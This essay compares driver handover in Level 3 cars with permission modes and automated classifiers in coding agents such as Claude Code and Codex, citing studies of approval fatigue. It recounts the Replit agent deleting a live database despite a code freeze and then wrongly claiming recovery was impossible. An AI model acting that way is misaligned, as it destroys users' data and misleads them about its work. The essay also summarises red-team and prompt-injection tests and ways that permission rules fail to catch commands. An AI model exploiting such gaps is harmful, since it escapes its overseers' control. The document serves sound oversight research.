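The withdrawals therefore only partly support the claim under test. Apart from the price and BMW's grille, nothing suggests that adding eyes-off driving made an S-Class or a 7 Series a worse car for a human to drive. In eyes-off mode, both worked in far fewer conditions than a driverless taxi, but their buyers had no driverless saloon to choose instead. The evidence fits a weaker claim, that the eyes-off equipment cost too much for the little time it was useful. Cheaper sensors, or a system that worked in more conditions, could change that.

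Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), which would cover most motorway driving, not just traffic jams. S&P Global reports that carmakers from China to North America have publicly confirmed Level 3 plans. It expects better computers and cheaper sensors to make the next attempts more viable, but still forecasts that Level 3 will remain a niche until 2030. Stellantis would not say whether its next system will include Level 3.

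### Back to watching the road

Mercedes and BMW have replaced eyes-off driving with Level 2 systems that go faster and cost less but require the driver to watch the road throughout. BMW's system for the iX3 costs €1,450, about a quarter of the launch price of Personal Pilot L3. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes when the driver looks in the side mirror. In town, it can stop at a red light and set off again.

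Mercedes has split assisted driving between two systems. Hands-free Assist works on motorways at up to 130 km/h and was due in Germany at the end of 2026, according to *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026). A version for approved American highways, at up to 85 mph, should follow in spring 2027, according to *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia). MB.Drive Assist Pro follows a whole navigation route, including city junctions and traffic lights, but drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. Mercedes had told WardsAuto that this system would reach the US in 2026, but now says the first half of 2027.

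These cars do more of the driving than the Level 3 cars did, and in more places, but the driver must legally supervise all of it. The driver is the backup for the brakes, the steering and the software, which is a large part of why the systems are cheap. This arrangement also requires the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge warned about.

BMW uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention, and the iX3 won't set off if the camera finds that the driver isn't looking at the road. Like the attention checks in Regulation 157, the camera check solves only part of the problem, because a driver can look at the road without noticing what is happening on it.

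### Google's commuters

Google had tried a system of this kind more than a decade earlier. In autumn 2012 its self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, lent Lexus cars to employees outside the team for the motorway part of their commute. The volunteers drove onto the motorway, settled into a lane and switched on the automation. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew that a camera was filming them, according to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015).

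The volunteers liked it. One woman said she suddenly had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family. But one man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Other recordings showed people putting on make-up and one driver asleep. According to Business Insider, the sleeping driver was going about 55 mph.

Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, dropped the idea of handing control to a driver within days of a test user napping behind the wheel, according to John Krafcik, who became head of the project in 2015. He said it was hard for inattentive drivers to take over "because they have lost contextual awareness". Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017), which reports his account, dates the filmed tests to 2013. Waymo's own account describes a more gradual decision. The team spent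 some time on features that might keep drivers engaged, and looked at outside studies of slow takeovers. Another reason for the change was the chance to carry people who can't drive at all.

This was a weak experiment because Google did not publish how many volunteers there were or how often they looked away, and there was no comparison group. Waymo has also had a commercial interest in the story ever since, because it sells rides in cars that need no human driver. But the volunteers had more reasons to be careful than private owners do, since they had signed a promise, worked for the company that made the system and were on film.

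Google's drivers had to keep watching the road, as drivers must at Level 2 but not at Level 3. The trial is therefore better evidence about the dangers of the Level 2 systems that Mercedes and BMW sell now than about those of the Level 3 systems they withdrew. Attention cameras may have reduced the danger since the trial, because a car can now respond at once when its driver looks away.

### What Waymo's remote staff do

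Waymo's passengers take no part in driving. In its early minivans, they had two buttons, one to start the ride and one to make the car pull over when it could. But people still help the cars remotely, and in February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how.

Most of the companies described remote staff who can advise a vehicle but not drive it. At Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, remote specialists can suggest how to deal with an unusual road closure, but they can't steer or brake. If nobody answers a request, the lorry should still get itself to safety, for instance by pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Tesla was an exception, because its remote staff may drive a stuck car as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph.

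Waymo told the senator in its reply that its staff don't watch the cars. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to whichever agent is free and keeps driving itself in the meantime. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to which path to take around an obstacle. The car has usually resolved the matter before the agent answers, and it can reject the answer. A senior team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

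Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can move it out of the lane at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

About 70 of these agents were on duty at any moment, or one for every 43 cars, in a fleet of 3,000 that drove more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 340 miles of driving for each hour an agent worked, so the cars received at most 11 seconds of human attention per mile, even if the agents were never idle. The true figure is probably much lower, but nobody outside Waymo can calculate it. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

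The same report describes a case investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The car's ability to reject bad advice prevents such errors only when it can detect that the advice is bad.

About half the agents work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences. In his report, Markey treats this as a serious risk, partly because signals take longer to arrive. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from within the US. The extra tenth of a second would matter a lot to someone steering a car, but much less to someone answering a question about a blocked lane. Unfamiliarity with American road rules seems a more serious objection than the delay, though Waymo says it trains the agents in them.

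### Safety record and the freeway suspension

In its reply to Markey, Waymo reported that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The figure is Waymo's own, but the difference is large enough that moderate errors in the comparison would not eliminate it.

Good average performance can hide trouble on a particular kind of road. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department had already imposed a restriction over similar incidents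 earlier in the year, but Waymo's corrections had not stopped them.

The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped all freeway rides while it evaluated their performance. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Rides on ordinary streets continued. The California order stands until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

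BMW's Level 3 system also left roadworks to the driver. A driver who has just looked up from a film may handle them badly, but can at least read a sign or follow a worker's gesture. Waymo lost that fallback when it dropped the handover, and its remote staff are a poor substitute here. They respond to requests from the car, which won't send one about a closed road it doesn't recognise.

### Who supervises now

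In the Level 2 cars, the driver must again supervise the system, while a camera monitors the driver. Mercedes states that its systems "do not relieve the driver of their responsibility". People who still own a working Level 3 car must be ready to take over when prompted, as before.

In Waymo's cars, the software monitors its own driving and decides when to consult a person. Regulators review the driving afterwards and can withdraw permission to use a whole class of road, as California did. Mercedes is moving in this direction too, and a prototype driverless taxi based on its S-Class is on trial in Abu Dhabi.

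Waymo's freeway driving has a human supervisor again, for now. The company said it would continue testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). California's order covers driverless testing as well as passenger rides, so the specialists in that state will presumably have to sit at the wheel.

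## Permission modes in coding agents

Users of a coding agent decide which actions need a person's approval by choosing a permission mode, whereas Waymo's software determines when to consult a person. Approval requests take up the user's attention, and the agent loses time whenever nobody is there to answer them.

### How an agent runs a command

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The user types a request, such as "make the tests pass", and the program sends it to the model with a list of available tools. The model might return an instruction to read a file, edit one or run a shell command. The program carries out the instruction and sends the result to the model, which returns another instruction. This continues until the model returns a final message or the user interrupts.

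The model can therefore only propose an action. The surrounding program has to execute it, so a permission mode takes effect in that program. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows.

### One deletion in different modes

Suppose Claude Code's model proposes the command `rm -rf reports`, which permanently deletes the "reports" folder and everything in it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes what happens next in each mode.

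In Manual mode, the program shows the command and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. The user can also write rules in advance. An "allow" rule for `rm` lets the deletion run without a prompt, an "ask" rule forces a prompt, and a "deny" rule blocks the command in every mode. Two other modes work like preset rules. "Accept edits" lets the agent change and delete files inside the project, while "don't ask" refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt.

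In auto mode, a second model called the classifier stands in for the person. The program applies the user's rules first, then allows most file reading and editing inside the project. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including a deletion command that no rule covers. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. A persuasive argument from the agent or a hostile web page therefore can't influence it directly.

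Before the deletion, the program also checks whether the project contains work that the user hasn't saved in version control, and passes the result to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. A direct request to delete the reports folder can override this. A vague request to tidy up probably can't, because Anthropic says that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

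In bypass mode, the command runs at once. But Claude Code protects a few important targets, including the user's home folder, from silent deletion in every ordinary mode.

| Setting in a terminal session | Deleting a project folder | Deleting the home folder |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks | Asks |
| Manual, with a rule allowing `rm` | Runs | Asks |
| Accept edits | Runs | Asks |
| Don't ask | Refuses unless a rule allows it | Refuses |
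| Auto | Classifier decides | Asks for two minutes, then refuses |
| Bypass | Runs | Asks for two minutes, then refuses |

A user can remove even the last prompt in bypass mode, through a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions".

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on a sandbox, a set of limits the operating system enforces on what a command can reach. In its usual configuration, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If the reports folder is inside the project, the deletion runs without a prompt. If the folder is outside, Codex must ask the user or, in a mode called Auto-review, a second AI agent. With full access, Codex runs commands without a sandbox or approval.

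OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists reducing "approval fatigue" as one purpose of this design. The drawback is that nobody reviews deletions inside the project. OpenAI recommends the configuration for folders under version control, which can restore any committed file. The sandbox stops Codex from deleting the commit history. For other folders, OpenAI recommends read-only access.

### What people do with prompts

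Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone can't show this, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would approve too. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired or bored, approves around 99% of the requests it receives.

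The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting one may only mean asking for changes, so the gap between 39% and 3% probably exaggerates the difference in attention. It still shows that users are willing to reject what the agent proposes when they have something substantial to consider.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that let shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. If those are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote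 a very broad one; if they are percentages of the rule-writers, about a quarter of active users have such a rule.

Sixty-two percent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

Trębacz and colleagues found similar behaviour at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

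Both companies published these findings to promote their automated checks, and both benefit when customers let agents run longer. But the rules people have written are easy to count, and two competitors found the same pattern.

### How a prompt becomes a habit

A permission prompt relies on the person to read the command, work out what it does and compare that with what they wanted. Anthropic says that developers using prompts have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Separate research by Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so they have a lot of experience answering prompts.

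Suppose, using invented numbers, that reading a permission prompt properly takes ten seconds and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. The user then spends about 2.8 hours reading for every dangerous command that appears. If the user notices only one in five, catching one takes about 14 hours of reading. Clicking "yes" without reading takes a second and is the right choice for 999 of every 1,000 prompts.

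In the pG > C model, p is very low here and the user incurs C at every prompt, so people unsurprisingly stop reading. Bainbridge's point about vigilance also applies, since very little happens in a long series of harmless commands. The prompts make the problem worse, because approving each harmless one gets the user more used to approving the next.

### Broad rules and accidental autonomy

Users can have a sensible reason to write a broad rule, such as avoiding repeated prompts. If an agent needs to run `python test.py` 30 times in an afternoon, the user might allow every command that begins with `python`. But a Python program can do almost anything the user can, so the agent can now delete the reports folder without a prompt. Claude Code's protection for the home folder may not help, because it checks for particular deletion commands and can miss a deletion inside a program.

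The status bar still shows "manual mode on". The user meant only to stop approving tests, but the rule removed supervision from a large part of what the agent can do. Bainbridge warned about this kind of confusion over which tasks the person is handling and which the machine is handling. Bypass mode is more dangerous but more explicit, because Claude Code shows a warning the first time and asks the user to accept responsibility.

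Anthropic's auto mode suspends these broad rules so that the classifier can examine the commands they cover. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. If a user with a broad Python rule switches to Manual mode to supervise the agent more closely, Python commands get less oversight, because neither the classifier nor a person reviews them.

Narrow rules remain active in auto mode and can still let through a destructive command that their author didn't anticipate. A setting sends all shell commands to the classifier instead, which adds some delay. OpenAI's *Auto-review* similarly advises users to allow specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, because broad rules "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard".

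Shortcuts have a similar effect. In 2026, OpenAI removed the `--full-auto` option from Codex's command for unattended runs. Many scripts had used it because it was the easiest way to make the agent run automatically, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026).

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

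Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does after a user's message until it next stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Newcomers approve each step beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that experienced users catch more problems, since some of their interruptions may replace refusals that a newcomer would have made at a prompt.

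The reasons for interrupting also suggest that people were mostly steering the work. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action is not listed as a separate reason. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the conversations to check the sorting.

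Another weakness of the comparison is that people who reach 750 sessions like the tool enough to keep using it, and may have been more willing to delegate from the start. The increase in automatic approval may therefore be partly due to less willing users leaving, as well as to people changing their behavior.

People also appear to supervise agents less on harder work. In a separate sample of agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, humans had some form of involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic attributes this partly to the difficulty of approving every step as the number of steps grows. The result is a concern for anyone relying on step-by-step approval, because complex tasks also offer more opportunities for mistakes that are hard to spot.

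Most turns were too short for the person to lose track, with a median of about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, which leaves a returning person much more to catch up on.

### When the classifier keeps saying no

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a safer alternative to bypassing all permission checks. Under the old default, the agent asked for approval so often that a user couldn't start a large task and walk away. Prompts meant for a user who was present made unsupervised runs worse, because the work stops when nobody answers.

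When auto mode blocks a command, the model receives the reason and can usually look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

A permission prompt resembles the handover in a Level 3 car, except that the user has no deadline. The agent can wait while the user reads the history, inspects the files or looks up an unfamiliar command.

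The user may still be out of the loop when a prompt appears. After two hours of work, the prompt shows one command, which may depend on dozens of decisions the user never saw. It deserves more care than an ordinary prompt because the classifier has just blocked the agent several times. Yet repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, according to Anthropic. Many of these prompts will therefore be false alarms, and approving them restores uninterrupted work, so users may be tempted to treat them like any other prompt.

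Codex makes reflexive approval harder. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, it ends the current turn instead of offering the user a command to approve. The user can approve a refused action from a list for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse. This is slower than clicking "yes" and gives the user a reason to find out what went wrong.

Claude Code does set a deadline for approving the home-folder deletion. In auto and bypass modes, the user has two minutes to answer and can stop the countdown by pressing any key. Otherwise, the program blocks the command and the agent carries on with something else. After three unanswered prompts, it blocks such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message. A Level 3 car also defaults to a safe action when its driver doesn't respond, but blocking a deletion is much easier than finding somewhere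 to stop on a motorway.

### Nobody at the keyboard

Programmers also run agents from scripts and scheduled jobs, where there is no screen to show a prompt on. When Anthropic first described auto mode, Claude Code ended such a run once the number of blocked actions reached the limit. According to its current documentation, the program refuses the action and lets the agent keep working.

The new behaviour keeps a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also gives a misguided agent more attempts at a dangerous command. Suppose the classifier misses one dangerous command in 20 and each attempt is independent. An agent that stops after three attempts has a 14% chance of getting one through, and an agent that makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance. Real attempts would resemble one another, so the true difference may be smaller, but limiting attempts still provides protection when the classifier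 is imperfect.

Recent versions of Claude Code start non-interactive runs in Manual mode unless the user selects another one. Since nobody is there to ask, the program refuses any action that requires approval unless the user arranged that approval in advance. In these runs, "Manual" therefore means working unsupervised with a strict list of permissions. If too many actions are blocked in an ordinary session left open overnight, the session can instead wait at a prompt until morning.

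### The new default

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. From 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. Customers on enterprise plans and cloud services had to opt in at first. Later versions extended the default to every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations using Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law. In October, Anthropic said it would bring the same default to most of its Claude apps the following week.

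Anthropic based the decision partly on an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. It also cited productivity, since users at business customers that adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed changes submitted for review). Those customers chose to adopt it, so some of the difference may come from their enthusiasm for agents. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

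OpenAI's documentation still names the user as the default reviewer for Codex. The optional Auto-review could spare the user many interruptions, judging by an example from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in the older mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the refused actions, and the other three led to a question for a person.

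### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent made by the coding platform Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to the live system. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 18 July.

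The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it. The agent also wrote that it had panicked and ignored instructions to wait for human approval. These statements became the most famous part of the story, but they are weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model can explain its behaviour fluently whether or not the explanation is true, as the agent's mistake about the recovery shows.

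Lemkin believed the system was in a protected mode, but the freeze evidently didn't restrict the agent, which still had the access it needed to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, "to prevent this categorically", as Tom's Hardware quotes him. Replit also worked on better ways to restore data and on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code.

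Separating the databases is the strongest of these remedies because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. It also protects users who never think to declare a freeze.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier is meant to enforce restrictions that users state in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", it should block attempts to upload code until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code sometimes shortens long conversations to save space. If the user's message is removed, the restriction can be lost. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

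A written permission rule may cover less than its author expects. For example, a rule that requires approval for any command starting with `git push` doesn't match the same command with an option between `git` and `push`. Users who need a dependable checkpoint have to test which commands it catches.

### Plans and pull requests

People who no longer approve individual commands can still review the agent's plans and its finished work. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent normally reads the project and writes a proposal but can't edit the code until the user approves. The user can change the proposal in a text editor, ask for another version or accept it. One of the options for accepting it also turns on auto mode, so a single approval can cover hours of work.

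At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, engineer Kai Zhou left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and it had three pull requests ready in the morning. Vorwerck describes this and other customers' experiences on Anthropic's own website, so they show how enthusiastic users work but don't establish how often such runs succeed.

These users still approve individual actions for some kinds of work. Zhou does so when the agent reviews a colleague's code. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, checks each action when the agent works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. In all three cases, a mistake would affect somebody else before anyone could review the finished work.

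Reviewing finished code works best when the reviewer can reject it without losing anything. A reviewer can easily discard an unwanted edit in a pull request, but can't take back a leaked password or restore a deleted database that has no backup. In auto mode, the classifier therefore has to stop such actions as they happen. By default, it also blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved.

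## Human approval tested against an automated check

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for the experiment that helped make auto mode the default in Claude Code. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

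The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. They refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue explains only part of the poor result, since even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands. The late-session refusal rate of 5% is close to the 3% of prompts that Claude Code's users normally refuse. The two groups are different, but the similarity suggests that by then the testers hardly distinguished dangerous commands from ordinary ones.

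A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic did not publish how often either side refused harmless commands in this experiment. But Anthropic reported that in an earlier test on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

### What the testers added

Anthropic also reported that the classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers let through, and the testers stopped six that the classifier let through. The other numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

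| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The human reviewer would have added 0.6 percentage points.

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they refused only six. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too. Anthropic does not say how many different commands the study used, so a few difficult ones could explain this result.

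It also matters whether the person or the automated check makes the final decision. If the testers could have overruled every block, and had made the same decisions as at an ordinary prompt, the combination would have stopped only the 137 commands that both the testers and the check rejected. People would probably take more care after a warning, but the calculation supports Codex's rule that its reviewer checks an action again after the user approves it.

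### What the testers did not know

The testers lacked much of what makes a user a useful reviewer. Developers working on their own code may know that a folder holds the only copy of something, and they suffer if it disappears, whereas the testers had nothing to lose. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them, so it is hard to say how much the result would differ with real users.

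Each decision also concerned a single, clearly dangerous command, which tests whether people notice danger. But a user's main advantage over a classifier is knowing what they asked for. A developer who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request, for example, knows whether that includes overwriting its commit history. Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

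Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests with a clear purpose but an unclear target, scope or level of risk, and examined 253 resulting actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized. More than a third of the 253 were edits to project files, which the classifier does not review. Among the 160 it did review, it let through 70% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 32% of those it should have allowed.

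Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work. They also tested an early version, in April 2026. Even so, the large difference from 89% suggests that the classifier is much better at spotting an obviously dangerous command than at working out what a vague request permits.

### How often danger appears

The value of a human reviewer also depends on how common dangerous commands are. Suppose ten in every 10,000 commands are dangerous. At the rates Anthropic measured, the classifier would stop about nine of the ten, along with about 40 harmless commands. A person who reviewed the commands that the classifier let through, as inattentively as the testers did, would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one more dangerous command.

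Suppose a careful reader spends ten seconds on each command and catches 80% of the dangerous ones the classifier misses. Reading all 10,000 commands takes 28 hours, or about 32 hours on average for each additional dangerous command caught. If the agent is working on a live payment system where one command in 20 is dangerous, the same ten dangerous commands appear among 200. Reading those 200 takes 33 minutes, or about 38 minutes on average for each additional dangerous command caught.

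The 80% and both danger rates are invented, but the example shows why asking the same person for approval can be a waste of time on routine coding and well worth it on a live system. In the pG > C model, p is 50 times higher for the live system. G is probably higher too, because a mistake on a payment system does more harm.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A seven on the ten-point severity scale meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

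Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers real work, but it didn't assign users to a mode at random. Auto mode was still optional, and some people, like the Gusto engineer who works on live infrastructure, avoid it for their riskiest tasks. Anthropic also recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Sessions with manual approval may therefore have had more opportunities for serious damage.

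A difference in tasks could produce the whole gap. Suppose that, in both modes, serious harm occurs in 30% of flagged sessions that touch live systems and in none of the others. If 21% of the manual sessions and 8% of the auto sessions touch live systems, the rates of serious harm will be exactly 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the mode makes no difference.

The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more chances to do harm. The percentages describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how many there were or what share of each mode's sessions they made up. The result is consistent with the experiment, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier prevents more harm than people do.

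### Tests meant to defeat the classifier

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks placed in records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, and Apollo tested it again. Some attacks in the second round came from a set that Anthropic never had access to.

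The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. The gain on unseen attacks matters most because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to them. Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use. Anthropic gives no figure for how people would have done on the same attacks.

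Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed, and therefore no classifier, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

The same test is more informative about Auto-review, OpenAI's automated reviewer. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Anthropic, a competitor, paid for the test and published the results shortly after OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review.

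The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the case against constant human approval convincing, but he noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

### When prompts show the consequences

Independent researchers have found that people are much better reviewers in other settings. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests in office tasks. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

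Some requests looked harmless in isolation. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a report. Both the tool and the recipient are permitted, but the agent built the report from the raw invoices several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 people different amounts of help in spotting such problems.

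| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

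Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Whether organising that information around the consequence helped further is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was a gain of 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point decline.

The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take a developer 55 minutes. A detailed prompt therefore suits a few important decisions better than a stream of routine commands.

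Even with the short description, people refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that half the requests were unsafe, so people soon learned that refusing was often right. They also made only 12 decisions and had no other task. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to how developers encounter approval prompts.

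People do worse when they have no particular reason to suspect the agent. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 303 participants in which only 8.6% noticed an agent misbehaving. With alerts that interrupted their work, 25% did.

Supervision can still help people who are following what the agent does. According to *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent as it used websites were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

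### Asking less often

If people read more carefully when prompts are rare, an automated check could handle routine actions and leave the rest to them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

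People who had to approve each of 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. This group saw 44% fewer prompts and should have refused most of them, but it blocked slightly fewer of the seven (53.9%).

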